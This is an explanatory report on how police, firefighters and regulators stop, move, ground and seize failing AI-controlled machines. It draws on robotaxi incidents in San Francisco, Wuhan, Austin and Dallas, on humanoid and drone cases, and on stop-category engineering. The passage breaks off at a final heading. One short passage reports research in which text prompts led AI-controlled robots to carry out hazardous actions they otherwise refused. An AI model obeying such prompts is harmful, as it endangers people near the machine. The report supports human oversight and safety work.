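# Government powers to physically stop, contain and seize malfunctioning AI-controlled machines

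## What does it mean for a government to intervene physically in an AI failure?

Physical intervention is official action that changes where a machine is, whether it moves, or who holds it. Examples include a police officer getting into a stalled driverless car and driving it out of a junction, and a regulator ordering a company to take every car of one model off the road. This report covers cars, delivery robots, drones and humanoid robots that run on AI without a person controlling them from moment to moment.

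Governments can also deal with the software alone. In a software audit, officials examine a system's code, logs, simulations and safety documents. They can press the manufacturer to issue an over-the-air update, which sends a corrected version to every machine by network. Both can prevent another failure, but a car that is blocking a fire engine still has to be moved. Most of the evidence on how officials intervene physically comes from driverless cars.

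### Embodied AI

Researchers call an AI system embodied when it senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places such systems in the overlap between the older technologies of industrial robots, which have bodies but little ability to reason, and software agents, which reason and act but have no bodies. It acknowledges that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly and emphasizes that these systems must act on uncertain sensor readings and incomplete knowledge. *Make Room for Robots*, by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, follows the International Organization for Standardization and defines a robot as any physical machine that senses, decides and acts in a shared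 environment. This definition covers both robot vacuum cleaners and robotaxis.

A robot's bad decision can hurt someone directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually has to pass through a person, who may ignore it. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow of water are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A developer can forbid a chatbot to give anyone bomb recipes, but no one can write an equally simple ban on pouring, because whether the movement is dangerous depends on what is in the room. The person best placed to see that is often standing next to the machine.

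The machine also takes up space, so although stopping is the right response to many faults, it can create a new problem. A chatbot that crashes leaves its user without a service, but a delivery robot that breaks down may block a pavement that someone in a wheelchair needs to use.

Cutting the network link does not reliably stop a machine either. A company can switch off its chatbot at the data centre, but some robots carry their software with them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for example, runs on a humanoid's own computer, according to SiliconANGLE. British rules already require that a drone be able to return safely to the ground if communication or another system fails, as Perlo and colleagues note. They also count limited battery capacity among the hardware constraints that limit risk, but that is little help to an official who has to stop a moving machine immediately.

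### How far deployment has come

AI-controlled cars, delivery robots and drones already operate among the public. In Chicago, Coco and Serve Robotics have been testing food delivery robots on the pavements. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme. Moe and Andrews report in Issues in Science and Technology that over a quarter of them also submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. Petition signers are not a random sample, so these reports can't be used to estimate an accident rate, but they do show what kinds of problems to expect.

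Humanoids are at an earlier stage, though they are improving fast. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and tested them on ten household and light industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice attempts per task, then tried the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Results varied sharply by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

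Walking is well ahead of handling, at least in simulation. This is a public safety concern because a robot that walks well but grips badly can get to many places where its mistakes matter. Speed is another concern. Barez describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, roughly 25 kilometres an hour, which is faster than most police officers could chase it. The robot had a pre-mapped track, its own lane and a support crew following behind.

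Humanoids have begun to do real work in factories on a small scale. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to a Chinese news report on the model's factory trial, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in sequence for Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they ran, so the figure is weak evidence about rare failures.

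Homes are further off. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* still described humanoids as far from ready for them. But robot control can now improve a lot within months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems across many benchmarks. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but on five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could do in at least four attempts out of five rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026.

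### Four kinds of failure

Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. If it cannot continue because it has left that domain or something has broken, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. When the only problem is an ambiguous situation, the vehicle may first request remote assistance, in which a distant employee assesses the situation and sends advice or instructions but does not drive.

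**A machine freezes.** During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis came to dark traffic lights and asked remote staff to confirm what to do. Staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars froze where they were. Sixty-four needed someone to come and retrieve them. This is immobilisation, where a machine stops and cannot continue until a human moves or retrieves it. A stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still hold up an ambulance. Other machines cannot stop as simply. A drone has to come down somewhere, and a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on whoever is beside it.

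**A machine moves dangerously.** In Jersey City, an Avride delivery robot was in a collision that injured a cyclist. It then appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. A small pavement robot is about the easiest case, since one person can physically hold it back, which nobody can do with a car.

**A whole fleet fails at once.** The San Francisco power cut is also an example of this. Waymo disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages during it, a figure often mistaken for the number of stranded cars. Traffic rules require cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so each car was behaving sensibly by itself. The trouble was that so many of them needed help in the same few hours. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer quoted by Moe and Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, called it an "operational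 management failure". Cars that run the same software have the same weak points, and surface transport has no established rules for that.

**A machine is under hostile control.** Evidence of this comes mainly from research. Barez and colleagues used only text prompts to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things that the same systems refused to do when asked outright. An attack can also cause harm without making anything move. In 2016 attackers flooded the heating controllers of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, with network traffic. The controllers restarted repeatedly, leaving residents without heating for about a week in freezing weather.

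People at the scene can see that a machine has frozen or is moving dangerously, but they often cannot tell whether hostile control is the cause. A police officer will often have to respond to a stopped car without knowing whether it has a broken sensor, is waiting for a reply from remote staff or has come under attack.

### The ladder of intervention

The possible responses escalate from a phone call to destroying the machine. In the table, "operator" means the company or person responsible for running the machine, whether or not they made it.

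| Step | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | An official contacts the operator, who stops or moves the machine | Police officer, firefighter or emergency dispatcher |
| Direct the machine remotely | A message over a network stops the machine, reroutes it or keeps it out of an area | The operator's remote staff, at an official's request or order |
| Stop or move it by hand | Someone at the scene uses a stop control, or drives, pushes, lifts or tows the machine | Police officer, firefighter, tow crew or the operator's field staff |
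| Restrict its operation | An order limits where, when or in what numbers the machines may run | Safety regulator or licensing agency, sometimes a city through its permits |
| Ground the fleet | An order takes a whole model or fleet out of service | Safety regulator, sometimes a court |
| Seize and examine it | Officials take custody of the machine and its data | Police or accident investigators, often with a court's warrant |
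| Disable it by force | Officials damage the machine or bring it down | Police, or the armed forces in some drone cases |

Officials do not have to take these steps in order. Police who see a machine heading into a crowd may use force immediately, and a regulator can restrict a fleet without anyone having touched a car. The steps also differ in scale, since an officer deals with one machine in the road while a regulator's order covers hundreds. A grounding order leaves the vehicles where they are, so after a fleet failure somebody still has to collect them.

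Asking the operator to stop a machine requires knowing who the operator is and getting an answer. During the San Francisco power cut, one emergency dispatcher spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Operators of aerial drones are easier to identify because US rules require the drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. If an attacker has taken over a machine, the operator may be unable to do anything even if they answer at once, and a remote command may fail for the same reason. The remaining options have to be carried out in person.

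A recall differs from a grounding, which takes vehicles out of service. In the United States, a recall is the formal process by which a manufacturer remedies a safety defect, and the remedy can be an over-the-air update. A company can therefore recall thousands of cars without any of them going to a garage.

Which official has authority depends a good deal on where the machine is. Moe and Andrews distinguish four kinds of urban space. Inside private buildings, product safety rules and liability law apply. In semi-public places such as malls and subway platforms, the institution in charge sets the conditions. Streets and pavements come under traffic law and city permits. In US airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration's authority overrides most local control of flight. A city that can ban delivery robots from its pavements can therefore regulate drones mostly on matters such as noise and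 landing sites.

### Gaps in the existing rules

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups:

- **Physical:** deliberate harm and accidents.
- **Informational:** violations of privacy, and misinformation.
- **Economic:** lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power.
- **Social:** discrimination, unclear liability, lack of trust and transparency, unhealthy attachment to machines, and wider changes to how people live.

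Physical intervention mainly addresses the physical risks. It also affects some of the other risks, because a robot with cameras stores recordings, and whoever seizes the robot gets them too.

The researchers then checked how far policies in the United States, the European Union and Britain cover these risks for conventional robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents. Coverage was best for physical and informational risks. They found a significant lack of rules for every economic risk in all three categories. Even on physical safety, they argue, rules for industrial robots and vehicles will not cover the newer machines. Vehicle rules can assume that cars mostly stay on roads, and drone rules deal largely with aircraft that have no true autonomous navigation. The EU's Machinery Regulation is broader and requires that a machine not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", but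 it exempts autonomous vehicles and aerial drones. No one yet has a process for certifying a general-purpose robot that moves between homes, shops and schools. Barez, also one of Perlo's co-authors, adds that safety standards for industrial robots were developed for machines with predictable paths, which a factory could surround with a cage.

MassRobotics' *public facing robots in shared spaces* summarises a September 2025 workshop in Boston with participants from government, industry, healthcare and standards bodies. It concludes that most regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilots. None of those categories fits a machine that moves among people who never agreed to interact with it.

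Moe and Andrews are less worried. They think officials already have most of the tools they need, and they call private interiors perhaps the clearest case of this. Barez holds almost the opposite view, that vehicle-style regulation breaks down in homes and hospitals. They disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Moe and Andrews are thinking of robot vacuums and surgical robots, which do one job, while Barez is thinking of machines that plan how to do whatever they are told. Barez is more convincing on emergencies. Product liability settles who pays after an injury, and product safety rules govern what a company may sell, but neither covers how a police officer should stop a humanoid in somebody's kitchen.

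The rules are also vague about machines already in use. The Machinery Regulation requires that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery". Perlo and colleagues ask whether that means adjusting a robot's actions in real time, sending it an over-the-air update or something else, and whether the user, the government or a private body should monitor it. Investigators who seize a machine face similar uncertainty about how long its records must be kept. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems.

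## What have officials had to do when these machines failed in public?

Officials have mostly moved cars that stopped in the wrong place, or waited on the phone for the company to move them. Nearly all the American cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It had almost 4,000 cars on the road by August 2026, up from about 700 in early 2025, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

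### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator of robotaxi passenger services, describe what Waymo's robotaxis did. Waymo (2026) gave its account in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) followed in February, on behalf of the agency and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments. The timeline combines the two accounts.

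| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it to let other units in. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin ringing its hotline for first responders. |
| About 5:00 pm | The cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff climb far above normal, and replies slow down. |
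| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ring the hotline and ask Waymo to move that car. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sends robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area, and sends another at 5:37. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ring the hotline because a Waymo car is fully blocking Grant Avenue and a fire unit cannot pass. |
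| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 pm | City staff ring again about the ambulance, to ask when Waymo's field team will arrive. At about the same time Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of robotaxi incidents reach their peak. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Over the afternoon and evening, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

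The two filings differ on when the trouble started. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours and that the surge in requests began at about 5 pm. By then firefighters had moved one car and dispatchers had been calling the hotline for roughly two hours. Both accounts could be accurate, since the car at the substation may have stopped for some other reason. Even so, people on the street knew about the problem well before the company acted on it.

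Suspending the service did not clear the streets, and the busiest two hours for reports came afterwards.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and the other 63 or so ended only when someone retrieved the car. Waymo points out that the total includes some ordinary traffic delays, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The cars also got through about 7,000 dark signals, by the company's count in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But stuck cars held up an ambulance and two fire operations, and blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, in one case for 41 minutes.

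The number of cars that responders moved themselves is less clear. Waymo knew of two. The city's records contain at least four such incidents, and the city thinks the real number is higher because its crews had more urgent work than writing reports. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, testified that police had to help at four or more intersections, Futurism reported. The help she described included calling Waymo or a tow truck as well as moving cars by hand, so her testimony doesn't settle which count is right.

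Officials did all this while also responding to the blackout's other effects. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. Calls to the fire department rose by 58%. The city identified 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), and its representatives accepted that the city's responders were doing too much of the work of removing cars. They would not tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff the company has for each car. But that same week, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) published company figures of about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide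 for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of these cars. It also warns that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

### Fleets that nobody could clear quickly

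On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China, apparently because of a fault in the robotaxi system itself. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm. Traffic and transport officials went out with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

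When Baidu's robotaxis failed in Wuhan, officials had to help passengers as well as clear the roads. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some reportedly stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

These numbers are less reliable than San Francisco's. The figure of 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, and the two hours come from local media. "System failure" is also vague, since it could mean a fault in the cars' software, in the network or in Baidu's servers. An officer might be able to drive a car away if it had lost only its link to the company, but perhaps not if its own controls had failed.

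San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. This time Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreeing to limit where people could hail its cars and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones. Reports of stalled cars still came in more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery and stayed in the road for two hours because tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic.

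A flat battery makes a stalled car much harder to deal with, because an officer can't get in and drive it away. The Star reported that some motorists were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours. At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire. Waymo said that its cars "contributed to congestion" in one neighbourhood and that there were several causes. Waymo's explanation is plausible because so many people were leaving at once, but it doesn't explain why cars with little charge were in the crowd.

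### Single cars at emergency scenes

A single stopped car can also obstruct an emergency response. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin, Texas. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, an emergency medical commander told a council meeting that The Austin Chronicle covered. The ambulance took another route.

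Axios reconstructed the rest from a bystander's video. The car was sideways across the road, partway through a U-turn. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car's side to contact Waymo. He took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, and nearly another minute to turn off the automated driving and take the car to a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

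That video spread widely, but a second blockage during the same response may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars blocked it at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, over several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials have said that the car on Nueces Street did not affect patient care, but the Chronicle reports no such assessment for the queue of ambulances. Officials had also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the company was slow to set up the exclusion zone and made it much smaller.

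On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building killed three people. Jonathan Banda, a county deputy constable, lost time trying to get permission to move an empty Waymo car that was sitting sideways in a nearby street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes his body camera footage. Banda told the car several times to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote assistant came on the speaker, Banda explained that there was a fire around the corner. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to drive the car himself, but the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes and ended with Banda driving the car out of the street.

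Waymo disputes that the car blocked anyone, saying it was making a three-point turn and giving way to traffic, and that other vehicles passed unimpeded while Banda dealt with it. Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion* describes the car as "partially blocking" the fire engines' route, which is compatible with some vehicles getting past. The car could not have delayed the first crew, because it had arrived for a gas leak before the building exploded. It might have delayed later crews, since the fire eventually needed more than 100 firefighters. Whether or not it delayed anyone, a deputy spent three and a half minutes dealing with the empty car during the emergency.

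The identity check is meant to stop people from taking the company's cars by posing as police officers. But Banda was standing beside the car during an emergency, and the assistant asked for his details only after the remote attempt had failed. Asking at the start of the call would have saved some time.

Cars that keep moving have also caused trouble. In October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. On a California freeway in May 2026, highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted at a Waymo car that was driving through a closed lane. The officers had no equivalent of the QR code for a car moving at speed.

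Some call-outs don't involve a driving fault. Passengers fall asleep with no driver to wake them, and a remote assistant looking through a camera can't always tell whether they are breathing. When that happens in Austin, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

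### Complaints reach the federal regulator

Emergency responders had been complaining about driverless cars for years by August 2023. San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by the cars so far that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The incidents included cars blocking fire stations, driving into emergency scenes and nearly hitting staff.

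Much of the trouble arises because automated cars don't reliably follow hand signals. San Francisco firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try to direct it by hand. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone, and if remote staff can't move the car, the company may release it for the crew to drive. Each step takes somebody away from the emergency, and most of this effort would be unnecessary if the car responded to hand signals. Austin police have noticed since July 2023 that automated cars have trouble following them. Lieutenant William White told the council that the cars comply more with traffic signals than with officers. Police in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco described similar trouble to the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF).

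In spring 2026, responders from Austin and San Francisco complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in a private meeting. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises WIRED's report on the meeting. Carroll told the regulator that San Francisco was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Officials also said it could take up to three minutes to reach Waymo.

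The regulator responded on 8 July with a public letter to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It said that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, rejected the industry's habit of calling such events edge cases, meaning situations too unusual to have prepared the cars for. He wrote that emergency scenes are not rare and that a car unable to handle them has a "functional insufficiency".

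In the letter, NHTSA told developers to put their resources into fixing the problem, promised to schedule meetings with them by the end of the month and reminded them that it can take enforcement action, but it issued no orders. It did not name any company or give the number of incidents. A week later, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Morrison had pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but Axios noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same thing.

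Waymo declined to comment to Axios. By mid-August NHTSA had met several developers, and a Waymo spokesperson was telling reporters that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. This could be true without contradicting the cities, because Waymo's fleet had grown more than fivefold in about a year and a half. The rate per mile could have fallen a long way while the number of incidents rose. The spokesperson's claim is harder to reconcile with Carroll's claim that the cars had got worse at things they used to do well, and neither side published figures that would settle the question.

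In November 2026, more than three years after Austin police first noticed the hand-signal problem, Waymo formally acknowledged it by recalling its robotaxis. The recall covered how the vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person is directing traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The remedy was a software update.

### Humanoids, delivery robots and drones

The best-known incident with a humanoid robot happened during a staged display at a lantern festival in Taishan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong. A Unitree H1 approached the barrier in front of the spectators, then lurched towards an elderly woman and almost struck her with its head. Viewers of the video argued over whether it had attacked her or tripped. The robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, in an article that ScienceAlert republished, point out that a user controls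 an H1 with a handheld joystick, and they say AI was not the issue. If they are right, the incident reveals little about AI failures, though it still shows how close a heavy machine can get to a crowd before anyone stops it.

Drones can warn their user when they lose signal or run low on battery and need to return home, but no law requires a walking robot to have any such feature. Unitree's Go2 robot dog has automatic emergency cut-offs, but in one mode a remote operator has to trigger them.

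The Jersey City collision is the clearest case of a delivery robot injuring someone. The blocked pavements that drew complaints in Chicago are a smaller version of the problem caused by stalled robotaxis.

Only part of the routine that police and firefighters have worked out for robotaxis applies to humanoids and drones. Officers in Austin and Dallas solved the problem by sitting in the driver's seat, which humanoids and drones don't have. Responders could move a humanoid that froze in a doorway only if it were light enough to carry or safe enough to drag. If a drone came down, their main jobs would be to keep people away from it and find its owner. With either machine, they would still depend on a company hotline and risk a long wait when many machines failed at once.

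People can also cause what looks like a machine's failure. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In January 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote agent wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal finding reported by The Texas Tribune. In both cases, an officer at the scene would have seen what looked like a malfunctioning robotaxi. Only the company's records would show that a person had made the mistake in the school bus case.

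### Counting the failures

Cases become known mainly because someone complains or films them. Most of San Francisco's 42 blackout incidents were reported through calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and the city says its count of delays to public transport is far too low. Austin logged 248 problems with automated vehicles between 2023 and April 2026, but nobody had independently verified them.

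California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, knew even less. It learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same document says that Waymo's cars finished their trips and returned to the depot after the blackout, but omits the 63 or so that someone had to retrieve.

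Companies have the best data and have been reluctant to share it. In January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the figures voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. San Francisco still could not tell where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

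Errors also spread as one outlet repeats another. SFCTA's summary of the March hearing reported Waymo's 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as there were in the area. Jalopnik reported that the Austin shooting happened in San Francisco. The AI-generated summary in OECD's incident database entry *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* states the blockage as fact and omits Waymo's denial. The number of entries in such databases partly reflects the amount of news coverage.

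It is even harder to establish how often the cars block emergency vehicles. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, and its cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. Known blockages are rare relative to that amount of driving. But the average trip never goes near an emergency, so a fairer measure would be how often a car gets in the way when it meets an ambulance or a fire crew. Neither the company's filing nor the city's gives that figure or a comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances.

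Waymo has a good crash record, so a city could reasonably want more of its cars while still wanting them to stay out of the way of ambulances. The company estimates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that human drivers' mistakes seem to have caused the overwhelming majority.

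The harm from the delays is mostly unknown. The most worrying case is the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in San Francisco, but the city's filing does not describe the patient's condition or outcome. The harm from a delay that long depends on the condition, and in a cardiac arrest it could be fatal. To show that a robotaxi had made someone's injuries worse, investigators would need to match the times to medical records and work out when the ambulance would otherwise have arrived.

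California is starting to collect better data. Rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026 require companies to report every time a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or take over the driving. Each report must include how long the car was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether others from the same fleet were stuck at the time. Companies must also report their total mileage, so the state will be able to calculate how often cars get stuck per mile driven.

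## How can a person on the scene stop, move or hold such a machine?

How a person on the scene can stop, move or hold a machine depends largely on what it does when it loses power. A factory robot arm stays where it is, a car rolls on, a humanoid falls over and a drone drops. A car also has controls that a stranger already knows how to use. With most other robots, what the stop button does and where the maker put it matter much more.

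### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers classify stops into three categories, 0, 1 and 2, using IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Robot makers use the same categories in their manuals, as in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. The American standard NFPA 79 uses them too, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024). The table compares what each stop means for an arm on a fixed base and for a humanoid that has to balance.

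| Category | What happens | Fixed arm | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays up | The robot may collapse |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The arm stops on its planned path | Works if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The arm holds its position and can start again | The robot stays on its feet and can start again |

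A Category 0 stop, which cuts the power, suits a fixed arm because it relies on very few parts. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that brakes have to act at the same moment, since the joints would otherwise keep turning under their own inertia. The arm may swing off its programmed path as each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, but bolts hold the base to the floor, so the arm can't topple or travel. Hydraulic arms carry a further risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, warns that a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop onto a worker.

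ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets a factory choose category 0 or category 1 for the emergency stop. It doesn't offer category 2 for this purpose, presumably because that category leaves the motors powered and a fault could set the machine moving again.

A humanoid generally needs a category 1 stop. When someone presses the stop button on Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit makes the same controlled stop if it loses communication, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*.

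A controlled stop needs working legs, sensors and balance software, and any of these may be the part that has failed. The designer then has to choose between cutting the power, which lets the robot fall, and leaving it on, which lets a faulty robot keep moving. Cutting the power is clearly better if nobody is within reach, but it may not be if a child is holding the robot's hand.

Whatever the category, a stop should not depend on the machine's AI to carry it out. Factory engineers already work this way. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops all of a robot's motion independently of its control program. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit, a humanoid, has a separate safety controller, a simple industrial computer that handles only safety functions. A humanoid's stop can't be quite as independent as a robot arm's,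 because something has to keep the humanoid balanced while it stops. But the balancing software can be separate from the AI that decides what the robot does.

### A falling humanoid and a braking car

Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. If its motors lose power and it collapses, the energy released is its mass times gravity times the height of the fall:

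70 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 600 joules

A collapsing robot can release about as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight falling six metres. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of it, because the robot's centre of mass stays above the floor and its joints absorb some of the energy as they fold. The fall is worse if the robot stays rigid. If a rigid robot 1.8 metres tall topples over, with its mass spread evenly along its height, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. It can hit anyone closer than its height. If the robot sits down before its power goes off, its motors lower most of its weight gently.

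These figures are for a robot standing still. At 25 kilometres an hour, the pace of the half-marathon robot in Beijing, the same machine also has about 1,700 joules of kinetic energy.

With a car, the problem is distance. Take one travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, that brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

- Time to stop: 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds
- Distance: 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres

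At about 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels another 30 metres for each second between the decision to stop it and the start of braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a city street needs only about 12 metres to brake to a stop.

Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance but make a rear-end collision more likely. California's 2026 rules require companies testing automated cars to report braking above 5 metres per second squared if it lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators looked into inappropriate hard braking by cars from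 Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

Where the car stops also matters. An abrupt stop on a motorway or a railway crossing could be more dangerous than letting the car continue to the next exit. California's reports on immobilised cars must state whether the car stopped on rail tracks.

Nobody on foot can press a button on a car travelling at motorway speed. Until the car slows down, police have to rely on a remote command, if the company can send one, or on controlling the traffic around it.

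### What responders do with a driverless car

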